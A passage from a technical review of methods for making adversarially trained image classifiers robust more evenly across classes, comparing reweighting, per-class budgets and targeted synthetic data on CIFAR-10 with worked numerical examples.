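The extended labels of Amerehi and Healy greatly raised average robustness under PGD but hardly reduced the differences between classes. If y is the usual label of an image, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and z marks the type of alteration, the new label is

$$\tilde y = \big[(1-\delta)\,y,\;\; \delta\,z\big]$$

with δ set to 0.03. An attacked picture of a cat is then 97% "cat" and 3% "attacked".

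They claim in their abstract that this improves robustness by 53.50% and reduces class imbalance by 5.73%. Both figures are relative changes. The first is the change in the error rate under attack. The second is the change in the standard deviation of error between classes on clean images, which fell from 17.78 to 16.76 percentage points. The standard deviation was 15.65 for an ordinarily trained network, so the new labels removed about half of the unevenness that adversarial training had added.

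Amerehi and Healy also used the reassessed ImageNet labels. With these, the standard deviation on clean images was 12.78 points for ordinary training, 15.24 for adversarial training and 14.04 with the new labels. All three figures are lower than with the official labels, but adversarial training still adds about 2.5 points, so faulty test labels do not explain the unevenness it causes.

The new labels do not correct wrong ones. A picture that now looks like a dog still gets a label of 97% "cat", the same as a picture that is plainly a cat. Any benefit must come from marking images as attacked rather than from describing their content more accurately.

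### Safe inputs teach little

Synthetic inputs far from the boundary between two classes usually have the right label, but the network already classifies them correctly and learns little from them. Inputs near the boundary teach it more and are more often mislabelled. The usual training loss makes the link exact. If a network gives probability p to an input's label, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the score s of that class is

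$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s} = -(1-p)$$

so 1 − p measures how strongly the input changes that score. If the network's probabilities are accurate, 1 − p is also the chance that the label is wrong.

In an example with two equally common classes, a single feature is normally distributed within each class, with means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at 2 has a 98.2% probability of belonging to the class with the higher mean, and an input at 0.5 has a 73.1% probability. If both are labelled as that class, the input at 0.5 affects training about 15 times as much and is about 15 times as likely to be mislabelled.

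The problem is much worse for a class that overlaps with a close neighbour, because far fewer of its inputs are safe to label. In this example, 52% of the right-hand class lies where nobody could be more than 90% sure of the label from the feature alone. If the means were −2 and +2, only 7% would lie there.

Adversarial training increases the harm, because it trains the network to keep the same label for every change within the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.5, labelling an input at 0.3 as the right-hand class also trains the network to give that label at −0.2, where the left-hand class is more likely. Similarly, a dog picture mislabelled as a cat can train the network to label all dog pictures within the budget around it as cats.

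As a safeguard, *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) keeps altered pixels within a region around the original image, sized by how well separated the classes are. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a change smaller than r leaves an image closer to its original than to any real image of another class. But a limit that varied by class would be tightest for classes with close neighbours, where a targeted method most needs new variety.

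Targeted generation needs to find inputs that the network misclassifies but whose labels are certain, such as a picture that any person would call a cat but the network calls a dog. This requires a source of labels more reliable than the network. Another classifier, such as Wang and colleagues' filter or FERD's teacher, may not be reliable enough because it is likely to struggle with the same classes.

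People could label a sample of the synthetic images from each class without seeing the intended labels. With 200 images per class, an error rate of 10% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, precise enough to show whether cats are mislabelled much more often than cars. They should also label real images from the same classes, so that their own mistakes are not attributed to the generator.

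## Comparisons with methods that add no data, and the cost to other classes

Targeted synthetic data needs reliable labels for the classes that are hardest to classify. Methods that change only the training procedure avoid this problem because they keep the original images and labels. If they help the weakest class as much as synthetic data does, a generator may not be worth using.

### How training can favour weak classes

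FRL, Xu and colleagues' method, fine-tunes an adversarially trained network and limits how far any class's error may exceed the average. If a class exceeds the limit, FRL raises that class's weight in the loss or trains it with a larger perturbation budget.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CFA*, found that training with a larger perturbation budget can harm a weak class. They trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacked them all at 8/255. Robust accuracy on the easy classes rose with the training budget, but on bird, cat and deer it fell once the budget passed 8/255. Their explanation is that the features an attacker cannot change are less reliable in some classes. Suppose one such feature matches the label for 90% of the images in one class and 70% in another. A larger budget makes the network rely more on this feature, which lowers clean accuracy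 more in the second class and improves robustness less. CFA therefore sets a separate budget for each class, and a separate strength for the TRADES penalty on changed predictions.

According to *FERD*, balanced adversarial training (BAT) deals with two kinds of unfairness. Under attack, some classes have more of their images misclassified, and some classes are more often wrongly predicted for images from other classes. BAT adjusts the attack strength for each class and adds a constraint that pulls predictions towards a uniform distribution.

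WAT replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst class. It uses the Hedge algorithm, which repeatedly multiplies each class's weight by a factor that grows with its loss. Taken to the extreme, this puts all the weight on one class, which can make training unstable. CODAT, the method of Zhi and colleagues, limits how far the weights may move from equal shares. If R_k is the loss of class k under attack, R̄ the mean over K classes and s their standard deviation, the weights within that limit that give the highest total loss are

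$$p_k = \frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right)$$

where η sets the limit. Training with these weights is equivalent to minimising R̄ + √η·s. For three classes with losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 2.3 and η = 0.25, the weights are about 19, 25 and 57%. The formula gives a negative weight to any class whose loss is more than 1/√η standard deviations below the mean. Training would then raise the loss on that class, which is levelling down in the most literal sense. With η = 0.25, this happens only beyond two standard deviations. FAAL works in a similar way but measures the distance from equal shares by KL divergence.

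*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets weights and budgets based on pairs of classes that the network confuses, rather than on each class alone.

Other methods change the direction of the attack. An ordinary attack pushes an image towards any wrong class, while a targeted attack pushes it towards a chosen one. In *FAIR-TAT*, Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) count how often the network wrongly assigns images to each class, and target the classes with the most such errors more often. If the network often mistakes other animals for cats, it trains on more images of other animals that have been pushed towards the cat class. In *TRIX* (2025), they use ordinary attacks on weak classes and targeted attacks, which are weaker, on strong ones. They also use DAFA's formula for the weights and budgets.

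Shah and colleagues list hard adversarial example mining among the remedies for uneven robustness. It drops attacked images that the network already handles easily, so more of the training goes to difficult images without generating new ones.

Two further methods use distillation. Fair-ARD gives difficult classes more weight when training the student. ABSLD, from Zhao and colleagues, sharpens the teacher's labels for hard classes and softens them for easy ones. For example, if a teacher's raw scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, a softmax gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9%. Dividing the scores by 2 softens these to 51, 31 and 19%, and multiplying them by 2 sharpens them to 87, 12 and 2%. Both methods need a robust teacher, so their results are not directly comparable with those of methods that train a network without one.

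### Gains and losses on CIFAR-10

The most useful comparison comes from the TRIX study, in which Medi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each of seven methods, all built on TRADES. They used five random seeds and averaged the results over the last five epochs of each run. They evaluated the models with adaptive AutoAttack, a variant that adapts its starting points and stops attacking images that seem too hard. The table gives accuracies in percent. Its fifth column gives an upper limit, calculated from the average and worst-class accuracies, on the average change in the other nine classes compared with TRADES.

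| Method | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class | Other nine classes (points each) | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.17 | 49.74 | 23.11 | – | – |
| FRL | 82.89 | 45.32 | 26.71 | −5.3 | Large trade |
| BAT | 86.91 | 46.01 | 18.50 | −3.6 | Worse on both |
| WAT | 79.97 | 46.16 | 28.81 | −4.6 | Large trade |
| CFA | 79.65 | 50.81 | 26.89 | +0.8 | Better on both |
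| FAIR-TAT | 79.45 | 50.32 | 28.13 | +0.1 | Better on both |
| DAFA | 81.90 | 49.45 | 30.20 | −1.1 | Small trade |
| TRIX | 82.68 | 49.09 | 32.65 | −1.8 | Small trade |

CFA and FAIR-TAT are the only methods that raise the worst class's robust accuracy without lowering the average, but both lower average clean accuracy by more than 2.5 points. DAFA and TRIX raise the worst class more and keep clean accuracy within half a point of TRADES. DAFA lowers average robust accuracy by 0.3 points, which is close to the variation between models. FRL and WAT narrow the gap largely by weakening other classes, as the reweighting trial by Benz and colleagues did.

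The researchers who ran this comparison also developed two of the methods in it. In an earlier test by Lee and colleagues, who used the same network and attack, DAFA raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 21.3% to 30.5% and lowered the average from 49.8% to 49.1%. The two groups' results for DAFA are therefore fairly close. TRIX's worst-class accuracy is 2.5 points higher than DAFA's, about twice the standard deviation of either result, but the only evidence cited here for that difference comes from TRIX's developers.

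CODAT is missing from the table because Zhi and colleagues tested it with the standard AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy was 32.3% in the worst class and 46.6% on average, and its accuracy on clean images was 80.6%. They compare it with plain adversarial training, which had a robust accuracy of 18.8% in the worst class and 47.0% on average, only 0.4 points above CODAT's average. The loss in average robust accuracy is larger against TRADES, which reached 24.5% in the worst class and 49.5% on average in the same experiment. CODAT is 7.8 points better than TRADES in the worst class but about 3 points worse on average.

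Several of these papers rank methods by a single index that can hide levelling down. Lee and colleagues use ρ, and the values they report are the sum of the relative changes in worst-class and average accuracy. Suppose the average across ten classes is 50% and the worst class is at 20%. A 1% relative fall in the average takes 5 points in total from the ten classes, while a 1% relative rise in the worst class adds only 0.2 points. These changes cancel, so ρ is zero for a method that takes a total of 5.2 points from the other nine classes to give 0.2 to the weakest. The fairness elasticity coefficient of Zhi and colleagues has the same weakness.

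The results are less encouraging on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, no method in the TRIX comparison raised the worst class's robust accuracy above 3%. On STL-10, which has ten classes with only 500 training images each, DAFA raised the worst class from 7.7% to 10.7% in its developers' tests but lowered the average from 31.4% to 30.0%. Changing the weights adds no information about a class, so extra data may be more valuable when real images are this scarce.

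On CIFAR-10, some methods that add no data have raised worst-class robust accuracy by more than targeted synthetic data did in FERD, where favouring weak classes added 3.6 points over even allocation. FairAT, which alters hard images, raised it by 7.0 points over TRADES on a WRN-28-10. DAFA raised it by 8.0 points, from 26.2% to 34.2%, on a network of the same family but under a different attack. However, none of the methods in the table raises average robustness by nearly as much as a million generated images divided evenly between classes, which add 9 points. Synthetic data may therefore be better for raising average robustness, and class weights for spreading it more evenly. Training a network on generated images with DAFA's weights would show whether the two gains add up.

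### Why the neighbours of a weak class matter

Most earlier methods shift training effort from the easiest classes to the hardest. Lee and colleagues argue that these methods take effort from the wrong classes. Under attack, the network mostly misclassifies cats as dogs or other animals, and rarely as trucks or ships, so weakening the truck class does little for cats.

An initial experiment showed that how hard a class is depends on the other classes in the task. One network learned to classify cat, dog, horse, deer and bird, and another learned cat, airplane, ship, truck and automobile. Both used the same cat images, but cat was the least robust class among the animals and the most robust among the vehicles. A shortage of good cat images therefore cannot be the whole explanation for cat's weakness, which weakens the case for simply generating more of them.

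They also extended the two-class model of Xu and colleagues by varying the distance between the classes. As the classes move apart, the wider class's error and the gap in error both shrink. In the earlier one-feature example, moving the narrow class one unit further away cuts the gap under attack from 24 to 7 points. Experiments that paired bird with deer, horse or truck showed the same pattern, with the smallest gap for truck, the class furthest from bird.

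Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy was closely related to a class's average distance from the others, but not to its spread. This is evidence against the original model, in which spread alone makes a class weak. However, the researchers measured distance in the features of the trained network, where classes the network fails to separate will be close together. The experiment with animals and vehicles is stronger evidence because it changed the neighbours directly.

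Improving a class's robustness also does less harm when the loss falls on a neighbouring class than on a distant one. In a simple example, three classes lie along a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. Class A is centred at 0, B at 2 and C at −4, with boundaries halfway between them. Moving the boundary with B to reduce A's error by 2 points raises B's error by about 2.2 points. Getting the same improvement from the boundary with C would raise C's error by about 8.8 points, because few of A's inputs lie on that side.

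DAFA turns this idea into a weight for each class. Let p_i(j) be the average probability that the network gives to class j on attacked images of class i. For every pair, the method takes some weight from the easier class and gives it to the harder one:

$$W_i = 1+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\begin{cases} p_i(j)\,p_j(j) & \text{if } p_i(i)<p_j(j)\\ -\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i) & \text{if } p_i(i)>p_j(j)\end{cases}$$

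Suppose cat images get an average probability of 0.25 for dog and 0.02 for truck, while dog images get 0.5 for dog and truck images get 0.75 for truck. With λ = 1, the weight moved to cat is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 from dog and only 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015 from truck. Each transfer adds to one class what it subtracts from another, so the average weight stays at 1.

The method multiplies both the ordinary classification loss and the perturbation budget by W_i. With TRADES, the loss weights alone raised the worst class from 21.3% to 28.1%, the budgets alone raised it to 23.6%, and both together raised it to 30.5%. Giving a hard class a larger budget seems to contradict the findings behind CFA, and with plain adversarial training it lowered the worst class from 18.3% to 15.2%, while loss weights raised it to 25.5%. Lee and colleagues suggest that TRADES avoids the harm from larger budgets because it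 also trains on clean images. Without them, the model may assign the space around the hard class's clean images to other classes.

An experiment in the TRIX study also suggests that DAFA's weights matter more than the choice of attack. TRADES reached 26.8% accuracy in the worst class under PGD. Mixing ordinary and targeted attacks raised this to 28.2%, DAFA raised it to 36.5%, and the full TRIX method reached 38.9%.

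### Allocating synthetic images by pairs

The same reasoning applies to synthetic data. Adding cat images gives the cat class more weight in training, which should move the boundary between cats and dogs towards the dogs. The model would then misclassify fewer cats and more dogs. Tian and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they relaxed the robustness penalty on dog images.

A rule that looks at single classes can work against itself when two neighbours are both weak. Suppose a network gives attacked images of three classes these average probabilities:

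| Images of | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Allocating 3,000 synthetic images by probability of error gives cat 1,500, dog 1,200 and truck 300. Cat gets only 1.25 times as many as dog, so the new cat and dog images largely offset each other at the boundary between the two classes. DAFA's formula, used as an allocation rule with λ = 1, gives cat 1,315, dog 775 and truck 910. This raises the ratio of cat to dog images to 1.7 and gives truck about three times as many images as the first rule does.

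The risk is that dog becomes the weakest class. In DAFA's own tests on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy rose to 32.0% as λ increased to 1.5, then fell to 29.3% at λ = 2, where average robust and clean accuracy were also lower. A steep rule can therefore overshoot whether it is based on pairs of classes or on single classes.

Unlike weights, a generator could also add equal numbers of new cat and dog images that the network confuses with each other. This would leave the balance between the classes unchanged but could help the network place the boundary more accurately, which would benefit both classes. The labels of such images are the least certain, so the method would need a reliable way to check them.

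Lee and colleagues apply the pair rule to loss weights and budgets, not to amounts of synthetic data. UnbiasedNets, Feedback Learning and FERD all set the number of inputs for each class separately, so their results cannot show whether a pair rule would do better. FERD would be convenient for testing one because it already has a control that allocates inputs evenly.

### The trade-off between robustness and fairness

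Ma, Wang and Liu concluded in 2022, from experiments with larger budgets, that average robustness conflicts with evenness between classes. Budget experiments by Wei and colleagues partly support this. When their networks were most robust, around epochs 101 to 120, budgets above 8/255 helped the easy classes and hurt the hard ones. By epochs 181 to 200, when networks tend to overfit their attacked images, larger budgets helped every class, so the conflict depends on when training stops.

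Wei and colleagues claim that CFA improves both average robustness and fairness. Part of this improvement comes from parameter averaging, which means using a running average of the network's parameters over training instead of their final values. Lee and colleagues separated the effects by using CFA's own training settings:

| Method | Clean, average (%) | Robust, average (%) | Robust, worst class (%) |
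|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.08 | 48.91 | 20.42 |
| TRADES with ordinary averaging | 83.97 | 50.62 | 22.16 |
| CFA's class settings, no averaging | 81.72 | 49.82 | 22.58 |
| Full CFA | 79.81 | 50.78 | 27.62 |
| DAFA with ordinary averaging | 83.19 | 50.63 | 29.95 |

Ordinary averaging raises average robustness almost as much as full CFA does, without treating classes differently. CFA's class settings alone add about 2 points to the worst class, not much more than the variation between runs. Most of CFA's gain on the worst class appears only with its own form of averaging, which is meant to stabilise that class. When Lee and colleagues trained all methods with the same settings, CFA's average robust accuracy was 48.3%, compared with 49.8% for TRADES.

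DAFA with ordinary averaging is better evidence that improving fairness need not lower average robustness. Compared with TRADES with the same averaging, it raises the worst class's robust accuracy by 7.8 points and leaves the average unchanged. The other nine classes still lose an average of at least 0.9 points each, and clean accuracy falls by 0.8 points.

This is consistent with the theory. Near the lowest possible average error, a small shift of the boundary hardly changes the average, because one class gains almost exactly what the others lose. In the one-feature example, moving the threshold by 0.1 cuts the weak class's error by 3.6 points and raises the mean error by only 0.2. Larger shifts raise the mean error more for each point the weak class gains. A method can therefore make the classes more even while keeping the average about the same, but unless it also trains a better network,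 the weak class's gain in robustness is largely offset by losses in other classes.

### Compute, measurement and when to stop

DAFA takes little extra computation. It runs ordinary TRADES for the first 70 of 110 epochs, then calculates the weights from the network's predictions on attacked training images and keeps them fixed. A ten-step attack plus a training step takes about 11 passes through the network per image, so 110 epochs on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images take about 60 million passes. If a diffusion model needs 20 steps to make an image, a million images add 20 million passes, often through a larger network. Training the generator, labelling its images and checking them add more computation, and training on the larger dataset also takes longer unless the number of training steps stays fixed.

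Other researchers can avoid generating their own images by reusing an existing set, as Huang and colleagues did with the set from Wang and colleagues. A targeted set is harder to reuse because it depends on the weaknesses of one network. But cat is the weakest CIFAR-10 class in most robust models, so a shared set with extra cat images might still suit many of them.

Measuring weakness repeatedly may not be necessary. When Lee and colleagues calculated the weights after 10 epochs instead of 70, the worst class reached 29.6% rather than 30.5%, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either result. A single early measurement might also be enough for an allocation rule, although new images could change which classes are weak. CODAT, by contrast, recalculates its weights for every batch of 128 images. A batch has about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only one or two on CIFAR-100,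 so the losses measured on CIFAR-100 must be very noisy.

When training stops can matter as much as the method. In one ordinary adversarial training run by Wei and colleagues, average robust accuracy peaked at 53.2% in epoch 108, when the worst class was at 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average was 52.6% and the worst class was at 28.1%. This 4.6-point gain is larger than the effect of targeting in FERD. The other nine classes must have lost at least 10.6 points in total, so errors had also moved between classes. At this stage of training, worst-class accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one epoch to the next, while the average changed by less than 1.

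A targeted method that measures weakness at one such epoch may generate images to correct a temporary shift. Parameter averaging reduces this risk. In the tests with CFA's settings, it cut the standard deviation of worst-class accuracy from 1.7 to 0.4 points for TRADES and from 0.8 to 0.1 for DAFA.

Choosing the best epoch by worst-class accuracy requires validation images that the network does not train on. With 200 such images per class, a robust accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 3 points, so much of the apparent best epoch's lead may be due to chance. Setting aside more images makes the choice more reliable but leaves fewer real examples of the weak class for training.
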